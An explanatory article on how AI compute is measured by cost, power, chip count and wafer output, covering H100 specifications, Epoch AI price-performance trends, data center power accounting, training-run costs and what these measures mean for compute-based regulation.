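# Measuring AI compute by dollars, energy, chips and fabs, and what each measure means for governance

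## What does it mean to measure AI compute per dollar, per watt, per chip or per fab?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Almost all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centers. People who track it use different units: investors count dollars spent on chips, grid planners count watts, export officials count chips, and semiconductor analysts count the silicon wafers that factories turn into chips. Laws now use measures of compute too. US export controls restrict chips according to their peak performance. As Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A company can look large in one unit and modest in another, so readers of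 a compute figure need to know what was counted and how it was converted.

### Operations, chips and factories

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one fused step. Chip makers count this step as two FLOPs, but *Transformative AI and Compute*, an older essay series on AI hardware, warns that some people count it as one.

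FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, writes it as "FLOPS", which is easily mistaken for the plural of FLOP. The petaflop/s-day, common in older papers, measures total operations, though its name sounds like a speed. It equals 8.64e19 FLOP, which is what a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s does in one day.

A chip's speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits it uses to store each number, typically 32, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. The Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s (9.9e14) at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion at 16 bits because it assumes sparsity, a technique in which software sets half of the parameters to zero in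 a fixed pattern and the chip skips them. Analysts normally use the dense figure, in which the chip does every multiplication. The H100's sparse 8-bit speed is four times its dense 16-bit speed.

An AI chip is a processor built for this matrix arithmetic. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use in video games), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia's H100 performs 67 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits on its general-purpose units, and about 15 times as many at 16 bits on its specialised matrix units.

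A chip's speed depends on how fast it can fetch numbers as well as how fast it can do arithmetic on them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its memory, which is 3.35 trillion bytes per second for the H100. At that rate, a program keeps the H100's 16-bit matrix units fully busy only if it performs about 300 operations on each byte it fetches. The newer H200 has the same 16-bit FLOP/s but a bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so a program needs to perform only about 200 operations per byte. The H200 is therefore faster on memory-heavy work, a difference that FLOP/s doesn't measure.

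A chip's rated power, or thermal design power, is the heat its maker expects the cooling system to remove, which is roughly the most power the chip draws in sustained use. For the standard server version of the H100, it is 700 watts.

Chips are made in fabs, short for fabrication plants. A fab prints many copies of a chip's circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and a saw then cuts the wafer into dies, one for each copy. Nvidia owns no fabs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its H100 chip. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres (Nvidia, 2022), so only about 60 to 65 fit on a wafer. Some of these have defects, but the full design has 144 processing blocks and the server version of the H100 uses only 132, so Nvidia can still sell a die with a few faulty blocks. Separate plants make the H100's memory.

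### Capacity, training compute and ratios

Installed capacity is the combined speed of a stock of chips, measured in FLOP/s, much as a power station's capacity is measured in megawatts. It normally refers to the peak speed that manufacturers list, which real workloads do not reach. Capacity figures also differ in which chips they include. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the most detailed public estimates of AI hardware, counts chips sold. This exceeds the number in operation when new chips are waiting for data center space or old ones have been retired.

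Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It is like the total energy a power station delivers over a season, measured in megawatt-hours. A small cluster running for a year and a large one running for a month can use the same training compute, so the total alone is not enough to determine which one trained the model.

A ratio such as FLOP/s per dollar or FLOP/s per watt measures the quality of the hardware, not the amount. The units vary between sources. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) reports FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports FLOP per dollar instead, because it spreads the purchase price over two years of use. Two years is about 63 million seconds, so comparing the two series without converting the units gives an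 error of a factor of about 63 million.

### Four routes to one capacity

Dollars, watts, chips and wafers can each be converted to computing capacity with a ratio, such as compute per dollar. The table gives the four formulas, with the values for the H100 at 16-bit precision and the amounts for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

| Capacity in FLOP/s equals | Ratio for the H100 | Amount in 100,000 H100s |
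|---|---|---|
| dollars × FLOP/s per dollar | 3.3e10 to 3.8e10 | $3.0 to $2.6 billion |
| watts × FLOP/s per watt | 1.4e12 | 70 megawatts |
| chips × FLOP/s per chip | 9.9e14 | 100,000 chips |
| wafers × good chips per wafer × FLOP/s per chip | 50 × 9.9e14, or about 4.9e16 per wafer | 2,000 wafers |

Every row multiplies out to about 9.9e19 FLOP/s because each ratio is defined as capacity divided by the thing counted. A cluster of this size is realistic but no longer large. Erben and colleagues record that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached 100,000 H100s at a site in Memphis in July 2024. Epoch AI (2026) puts Colossus 2, another Memphis site and the largest known AI data center, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak performance as a given mix of chips).

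The entries are not equally reliable. The chip's speed comes from a specification sheet. Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' remarks. It puts an H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These prices cover only the chip on its module. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that servers, networks and buildings cost extra, so the whole cluster costs well over $2.6 to $3 billion. The wafer row is the least certain because it assumes a round 50 good chips per wafer, or about four in five dies passing, and TSMC and Nvidia do not publish the real share.

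Power needs the most care, since 70 megawatts is the rated power of the chips alone. In its estimates for AI clusters, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover ordinary processors, network switches and storage, which raises the example to about 127 megawatts. It then multiplies by the building's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the facility divided by the power reaching the computers. With a PUE of 1.2, chosen here for illustration, facility power is about 153 megawatts, more than twice the chip rating. The energy efficiency of the H100 falls from 1.4e12 FLOP/s per watt at the chip to about 6.5e11 at the facility. Dividing a data center's announced power by 700 watts will therefore give more than twice the actual number of H100s.

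Analysts use the identities mainly to estimate unpublished figures from published ones. Nvidia and AMD report revenue but not how many of each chip they sold. Epoch AI therefore splits their revenue among products, with the help of comments on earnings calls, and divides by an estimated average price to get the number of chips. Multiplying that number by each chip's FLOP/s and rated power gives the totals. An error in the price affects all of these estimates. If the true price was ten percent lower than the estimate, the true number of chips, FLOP/s and power are each about eleven percent higher than estimated.

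*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty to facility engineers, chip designers and accountants each developing their own measures, without common units or boundaries. As a result, a PUE value cannot be turned into FLOP/s per watt. No single number can be converted this way by itself, but the conversion is possible with the missing ratios, and is then as reliable as the least reliable of them. The data for these ratios is not available for all hardware. Epoch AI, for example, could not find a rated power for Google's TPU v5p or for several Chinese chips.

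### From capacity to training compute

Training compute follows from capacity through time and utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on the actual job:

Training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilization

Utilization stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models, and two to four months as the usual length of a leading training run. At 40 percent utilization, the 100,000 H100s would perform about 3.1e26 FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). With the same chips, hardware cost and dates, the total would be 1.5e26 at 20 percent and 4.6e26 at 60 percent. Utilization is also the hardest input for outsiders to observe.

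The European Commission (2025) recommends this formula to developers in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In one example, a small language model took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s. Assuming 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50 percent utilization, the Commission estimates that training used 6.5e23 FLOP. Total GPU-hours are enough for this calculation, so the developer doesn't need to know how many chips ran at once.

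A developer can check the answer without using hardware data. For a typical language model, training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments the model reads in training. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released with its weights, the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06e25. Where developers have disclosed enough to try both methods, the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates typically agree to within a factor of two. Some of that spread comes from inputs that the estimators had to guess. The Commission expects developers, who know their own inputs, to come within 30 percent.

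The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the example cluster trained at 8 bits with the same utilization, its 90-day total would be about 6e26 FLOP, with the same chips, at the same cost and with no rise in rated power. Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by arguing that precision makes only a marginal difference to capability between models with the same total FLOP. On that view, the extra operations are real additional training and should be counted.

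### Why the counts diverge

The choice of unit matters because FLOP/s per dollar, per watt, per chip and per wafer change at different rates. In a 2023 study of 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, Epoch AI found that FLOP/s per chip doubled every 2.3 years, FLOP per dollar every 2.1 years and FLOP/s per watt every 3 years, all measured at 32 bits, while memory bandwidth took about 4 years to double. Over a decade, those rates would give about 20 times the speed per chip, 27 times the compute per dollar and 10 times the compute per watt, but less than 6 times the memory bandwidth. A buyer with a fixed budget would therefore end the decade with very different machines from a buyer with a fixed power supply. The estimates have wide margins (the doubling time per dollar could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.9 years), and growth per dollar has been faster since 2023.

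Ratios can also change when the hardware doesn't. The fall in the H100's price from $30,000 to $26,000 raised its FLOP/s per dollar by 15 percent, and a better yield at the fab raises FLOP/s per wafer in the same way. A count of "H100s" covers two versions of the chip with different FLOP/s per watt. The version Nvidia sells for ordinary servers runs at 350 to 400 watts and does about 835 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. It is about 16 percent slower than the 700-watt version but gets at least 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, nearly 50 percent more.

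Differences between owners are larger still. Epoch AI compares chips by performance per dollar, using peak speed multiplied by the number of bits so that formats are comparable, and sets an H100 at its 2025 price to 1. The H20, a version that Nvidia weakened to satisfy US export rules, scores about 0.3, Nvidia's newer GB300 scores 2.3 and Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9. Part of Google's lead arises because Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but prices Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer buying the same TPUs would probably pay more and so get fewer FLOP/s per dollar.

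## How much compute does a dollar buy?

Price-performance is the usual name for FLOP/s per dollar and similar ratios. For a single chip, it is performance divided by price. A market-wide figure is harder to calculate because buyers split their spending among dozens of chips.

### Epoch AI's study of chip sales

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated the price-performance of all the major AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It measured each chip's speed as peak operations per second times bits, a product known as total processing performance (TPP). For each quarter it calculated:

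Performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Both sums cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. The result is an average weighted by spending, so a chip with low sales hardly affects it. If buyers spent half their money on H100s, which score 1 on Epoch AI's scale, and half on GB300s, which score 2.33, the average would be about 1.67.

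By this measure, price-performance grew by about 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years. The interval reflects scatter in the quarterly data, so it does not account for errors that affect the price estimates throughout.

The growth was very uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, average performance per dollar rose by only about 6 percent a year. The H100 and its close relative the H200 made up about 70 percent of spending for most of that time, and Epoch AI estimates that their price fell only slightly. Then Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 79 percent a year later, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2025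 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than chips bought in 2024.

The steps probably look sharper in the data than they were, for two reasons. Epoch AI uses a single price for every chip except the H100/H200 line, so its data miss any later price cuts and the average moves mainly when buyers switch chips. The flat stretch also includes the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, which scored only 0.31 and accounted for about a tenth of spending in the second quarter of 2024. Without it, that quarter's average would have been about 8 percent higher, still a small gain on early 2023.

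Epoch AI's table also shows that most of the growth in compute came from higher spending rather than better chips. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on the tracked chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the amount of compute sold per quarter rose 40-fold.

In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar at 32 bits doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI considered 2.5 years the more reliable estimate of hardware progress, because laboratories may simply have been moving to better GPUs. The same caution applies to the sales-weighted study, where a shift in what people buy counts as growth. The 2022 estimate for machine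 learning GPUs also had a wide interval, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the newer figure of 1.7 years, so the evidence that progress has sped up is suggestive but not strong.

### What $10 billion buys

The average covers chips that differ widely in compute per dollar. The table shows how much capacity $10 billion would buy if a company spent it all on one type of chip, at the prices in the sales-weighted study. The figures are for peak performance and cover only the chips.

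| Chip | Score (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Capacity from $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | 0.12 million H100e |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 0.38 million H100e |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 0.90 million H100e |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.7 million H100e |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 2.3 million H100e |

Google and Amazon appear to get far more compute per dollar than Nvidia's customers do. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI uses the market price for Nvidia's chips but procurement cost (what the owner pays its manufacturing partners) for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Procurement cost leaves out what Google and Amazon spend on designing the chips and any profit they make from renting them out.

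If Google sold the TPU v6e to outside customers at twice its procurement cost, the same $10 billion would buy 1.1 million H100e instead of 2.3 million. The TPU's lead over the GB300 in compute per dollar would shrink from about 150 percent to about 25 percent. At two and a half times procurement cost, the lead would disappear.

Procurement cost is the right price for estimating how much compute Google gets from its own budget, while market price applies when estimating what a startup or a government could buy. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers, so Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU costs to the average price that all customers pay. The measured price-performance of TPUs could then fall even if the chips stay the same.

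### From chips to data centers

To be useful, a chip needs a server, connections to other chips and power. A standard Nvidia server with eight H200 chips, the DGX H200, costs about $450,000, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. That is about $56,000 per chip, more than twice the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives for the chip alone. At the server price, $10 billion buys about 0.18 million H100e. Large buyers probably get discounts, but they also have to pay for the building.

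The industry usually quotes the cost of a whole data center per gigawatt of power, and the figures vary with what the gigawatt refers to. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical AI data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion up front. In its database of the largest data centers, Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. Per gigawatt of facility power, the total cost is nearer $30 billion, because overheads use some of that power. In October 2026, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, put the cost at about $50 billion, including the site, power, buildings, equipment, storage and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026).

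Comparing owning with renting requires converting the construction cost into a yearly cost. Epoch AI does this with a capital recovery factor, the share of the original price that an owner must earn back each year to cover wear and financing. It uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. The yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt of computing equipment then comes to about $8.5 billion. Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage imply that electricity makes up only about $0.6 billion of this. The total depends much more on how long the equipment is assumed to last. It is about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

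Renting compute can cost far more than owning it. Huang has put the price of a gigawatt at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of company disclosures, found that this matches deals lasting three to six months. Contracts of five years or longer cost roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. A customer who needs a gigawatt at short notice therefore pays more than four times what it costs an owner to provide one. Differences in how people define a gigawatt are too small to explain this gap.

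The yearly rents can be restated as hourly prices, which is how most cloud customers pay. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, on a disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center power, or about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt. At this ratio, the short-notice price is about $5.10 per H100e per hour, and the long-contract price is about $1.30 to $2.50. Newer chips get more compute out of each gigawatt, so their cost per H100e-hour would be lower.

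### The cost of a training run

Companies use a cluster for many jobs over several years, so analysts normally count only part of its cost, called the amortized cost, toward a single training run. Epoch AI found that this cost was growing 2.4-fold a year for large models and was hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced ones. About half went on GPUs, and the rest on other hardware and energy.

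The cluster of 100,000 H100s from the previous section performs about 3.1e26 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. The table shows how much the cost of that run varies across five ways of calculating it from the figures above.

| Method of pricing the run | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buy all the chips | $2.6 billion | $26,000 per chip |
| Amortize the chips over 90 days | $150 million | 24 percent of the price per year |
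| Amortize all hardware and add energy | about $300 million | chips are half of the total |
| Rent on a contract of five years or more | $280 to $540 million | $1.30 to $2.50 per H100e-hour |
| Rent at short notice | $1.1 billion | $5.10 per H100e-hour |

Every row of the table has the same training compute, but the costs differ by a factor of 17. An owner who counts all the hardware gets about 1e18 FLOP per dollar, while a customer renting at short notice gets less than 3e17. A law with a threshold in dollars would therefore need to specify the accounting method.

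### What company spending shows

AI developers rarely published their compute budgets before 2026, so outsiders had to estimate them. Epoch AI, for example, used press reports of Anthropic's projected 2025 revenue and losses, which together implied total spending of about $9.7 billion. Anthropic has since disclosed direct figures in its filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the company's compute and infrastructure expense as $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 77 percent from the previous quarter.

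In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You compares one quarter of Anthropic's compute spending, at an annualized rate close to $40 billion, with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute spending at about $50 billion for 2026.

Anthropic's compute has probably grown more slowly than its spending in recent months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5.0 billion of the third-quarter expense went on compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic has not published the price per gigawatt, but if it paid the $40 billion a year that Huang quoted, the $5.0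 billion bought about half a gigawatt for the quarter. At long-contract prices, the same money would have bought one to two gigawatts. Someone who knew only the spending total could therefore misjudge the capacity behind it by a factor of two to four.

The result also depends on which accounting figure an analyst uses. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its compute and infrastructure expense in the same period was $8.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Capital spending is the usual measure for companies that build their own data centers, but it misses most of the compute spending of a company that mainly rents.

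Promised spending, by contrast, can overstate the compute a company has now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of that total is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Cape Fear Advisors adds that about $214 billion of the commitments, as Anthropic stated them a week earlier, can be cancelled or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance. The total is useful evidence of Anthropic's plans but a poor measure of how many chips the company can use today.

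The largest cloud companies' capital spending was on track to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Part of that pays for future capacity, such as data center leases and power contracts. Adding the cloud companies' capital spending to AI developers' spending would count some compute twice. For example, when Anthropic rents chips from Google, the rent appears in Anthropic's expenses and the chips appear in Google's capital spending.

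### When dollars change and compute does not

As the rental market shows, scarcity can multiply the price of compute even when the number of chips stays the same. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes demand as still outstripping supply. As long as it does, some of the growth in spending reflects higher prices rather than more compute.

Inflation has a smaller effect. In the sales-weighted study, Epoch AI assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 throughout 2023, and the chip's score rises from 0.80 to 0.82 over that year only because prices are converted to 2025 dollars. Without this adjustment, price-performance grew by 45 percent a year instead of 49 percent.

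Taxes and subsidies change what buyers pay too. Epoch AI sets sales tax to zero in its data center model because most US states exempt the equipment, so its American figures already include a public subsidy. The US government takes 25 percent of the price of H200s that Nvidia sells in China, which pushes prices up there, though ChinaTalk reports that nobody outside the deals knows the final price. If Nvidia still wanted $26,000 per chip after that cut, it would have to charge about $34,700, and $10 billion would buy a quarter less compute. A dollar also buys less compute when chips are smuggled, because middlemen charge a premium for the same performance. Epoch AI warns that its prices are especially uncertain for restricted markets, where export officials most want accurate ones.

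Peak performance per dollar can also miss improvements. The sales-weighted study treats the H200 as an H100, so the H200's faster memory does not affect the result. Epoch AI has separately estimated that the capacity of AI chips to run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. For that kind of work, price-performance has probably improved faster than peak speed would suggest. Better software further lowers the price of a given capability.

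Dollar figures are still easier for outsiders to check than other measures of compute. Listed companies must publish audited annual accounts, and although Anthropic's third-quarter figures are unaudited, misstating them in a share offering would expose it to legal action. Payments also appear in both the buyer's and the seller's accounts, so outsiders can sometimes compare the two. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of short-term compute for the quarter without naming the supplier. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers, reported $5.03 billion of revenue from one unnamed customer in the same quarter. Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic, though neither company's filing confirms it. Outsiders rarely have two independent figures to compare for a count of chips.

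Measuring compute in dollars also lets analysts compare very different chips. They can add spending on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips without deciding how to weigh 8-bit against 16-bit operations. Prices reflect memory and networking as well as arithmetic, because buyers pay for the performance of the whole system. The total is most informative when analysts also know who sold the compute, how long the contract runs and whether the price includes the seller's profit.

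## How much compute does a watt buy?

Energy efficiency is the amount of compute hardware delivers per unit of power. It is usually measured in FLOP/s per watt, which equals FLOP per joule because a watt is one joule per second. In the first section's example, the H100's efficiency was less than half as high when measured for the whole facility as for the chip alone.

### From the chip to the grid connection

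A power figure can refer to the chip, the server, the computing hall, the facility or the grid connection. Server power includes the chips, ordinary processors, memory and the links between chips. Computing hall power, which engineers call "IT power", also includes the switches that connect servers and the machines that manage them. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

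Epoch AI estimated how much each step adds in a data center running Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each, at full load.

| Level | Power relative to the chips alone | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.00 | 41% |
| Servers | 1.53 | 63% |
| Computing hall (IT power) | 1.74 | 71% |
| Facility | 2.44 | 100% |

An H100 server needs 1.82 times the power of its chips, compared with 1.53 here. The first section's estimate of 153 megawatts for 100,000 H100s left out the switches between servers. Adding them at Epoch AI's rate of 14 percent gives about 174 megawatts.

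Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, covers only the step from the hall to the facility. Operators usually calculate it from energy use over a year. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 megawatts. Planners need a ratio that reflects peak demand, because the building must cope with the hottest days of the year. Epoch AI uses peak PUE, the facility's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. Without better evidence, it assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

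A data center can have a low PUE and still use its chips poorly, because the power drawn by idle chips and server fans counts as IT power. *From Chips to Grids*, by the think tank interface, criticizes European monitoring for covering PUE and total electricity but not how intensively operators use AI hardware.

The grid connection is the most power that a site can take from its utility. It can exceed the facility's peak use because operators keep some capacity in reserve for failures and expansion. Sources rarely agree on a site's power, even when the site is well documented. Epoch AI found six estimates of facility power per building at the Abilene, Texas, data center of Stargate, OpenAI's construction program. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

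### Announced, connected and drawn power

Announced power is the capacity a company plans to build. Connected power is what a site's electrical and cooling equipment can support today. Drawn power is what the site uses at a given moment.

Planned capacity can far exceed operating capacity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives Stargate's projected US capacity as more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026. Developers' plans also include land that has no customer yet. Lancium, which prepares sites for data centers, has leased out 4 gigawatts and has more than 15 gigawatts in development, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure*.

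Figures quoted as power in use are often estimates of capacity. For example, Epoch AI reached its widely quoted total of 30 gigawatts for the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 by multiplying the rated power of every chip the major manufacturers had sold by 2.5, to allow for servers, cooling and other overheads. The result is the power needed to run all of those chips at full load. Actual use would be lower if some chips were still waiting for a data center or running below their rating.

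The US government does not yet have good figures for drawn power either. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of data centers of one megawatt or more. The survey would have about 1,400 respondents and aims to replace estimates with data from each facility, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

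Power draw also changes very quickly. During training, hundreds of thousands of chips can start and stop together, making a site's demand jump or drop within milliseconds. In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) reported for Bloomberg that these swings are wearing out equipment. Dong Jing's Chinese summary of that report, *AI数据中心用电新难题*, cites an estimate by Drew Baglino, whose company makes equipment to manage such swings, that a one-gigawatt facility may briefly draw 1.5 gigawatts. A person involved in financing data centers told Bloomberg that some facilities were running only about 80 percent of the time. A single meter reading could therefore be far above or below the site's average.

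### How many chips fit in a gigawatt

Suppose that a company has a site with one gigawatt of facility power and fills it with one type of chip. The number of chips that fit is:

Chips = facility power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14 × peak PUE)

The 1.14 covers the rest of the computing hall, and the example uses a peak PUE of 1.2. An H100's share of its server's power is 1.27 kilowatts (700 watts × 1.82). Lenovo rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 135 kilowatts, or 1.88 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's Rubin, the newest chip with published server power, is sold in a 72-chip rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists the rack's power as up to 240 kilowatts, or up to 3.33 kilowatts per chip.

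The last column below converts the chips to H100-equivalents by dense 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does for data centers. An H100 reaches 2.0e15 FLOP/s, and Nvidia gives 17.5e15 for Rubin. For the GB300, the table uses 4.5e15. This is half the speed Nvidia advertises for the same generation of chip in an eight-chip server, because the advertised speed assumes sparsity. The chips in a GB300 rack probably run about a tenth faster than 4.5e15, so the GB300's total is probably slightly low.

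| Chip | Facility power per chip | Chips in 1 GW | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.74 kW | 574,000 | 0.57 million H100e |
| GB300 | 2.57 kW | 390,000 | 0.89 million H100e |
| Rubin | 4.56 kW | 219,000 | 1.9 million H100e |

The site would hold fewer than half as many Rubin chips as H100s but have 3.4 times the peak capacity.

The assumptions affect capacity less than the choice of chip does. A peak PUE of 1.4 would reduce every capacity in the table by 14 percent. If the gigawatt were IT power instead of facility power, every capacity would rise by 20 percent. The Rubin row is the least certain because suppliers give different power figures for the rack. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, which would give 2.1 million H100e. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* rates the rack at 330 kilowatts,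 which would give 1.4 million.

Operators may also fit more chips into the same power budget by reserving less than each rack's maximum power. Nvidia sells software, DSX MaxLPS, that moves unused power between racks. Nvidia reports that in a test of inference (running a trained model), the software cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts with no loss of output. That would leave room for 39 percent more racks. Nvidia also projects that up to 40 percent more Rubin chips could fit in the same power budget. A site with 40 percent more chips would have 40 percent more peak FLOP/s on paper, but not enough power to run every chip at its rated maximum at once.

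### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has doubled every two years. The most efficient chips it covered at 16 bits were Meta's MTIA, which Meta designed for its own use, at up to 2.1e12 FLOP/s per watt, and the H100, at up to 1.4e12. Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 chips, described in the first section, found slower growth, about 26 percent a year, but it covered a broader set of chips and measured them at 32 bits.

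Whole clusters have improved at a similar rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI clusters doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled about once a year, which implies that efficiency improved by between a quarter and a third each year. In the one-gigawatt example, the 3.4-fold gain from the H100 (launched in 2022) to Rubin (2026) is about 36 percent a year.

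The result depends heavily on the number format. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts for a Rubin chip when it compares its four-chip board with older hardware. At that power, Rubin performs about 3.4 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as an H100 but only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations, a gain of about 12 percent a year. Most of the recent improvement has therefore gone to developers who can train or run their models with fewer than 16 bits.

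Power figures understate growth in compute because efficiency keeps rising. Epoch AI reports that the record for IT power in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is about 2.3-fold growth a year. If efficiency rose by 40 percent a year, the record site's computing capacity would have grown about 3.2-fold a year.

### How far efficiency can go

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the most efficient chip that manufacturers could make with today's basic technology. CMOS is the type of transistor circuit that nearly all digital chips use. Ho and colleagues added the two largest energy costs of an operation:

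Energy per FLOP = (energy per transistor switch × switches per FLOP) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × wires per FLOP × voltage²)

The first term is the energy to switch transistors on and off. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3e-21 joules at room temperature, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Transistors need much more to work reliably, so Ho and colleagues use a range of 3e-20 to 1e-18 joules per switch. To estimate the number of switches, they start from a 4-bit multiplier circuit, which needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of these switch in a typical operation, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. The maximum is 3,000, to allow for circuits that control the arithmetic.

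The second term is the energy needed to charge the tiny wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues assumed at least one wire per switching transistor, an average wire length of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They left out the energy lost to current leaking through idle transistors because in most cases it was much smaller than the other terms.

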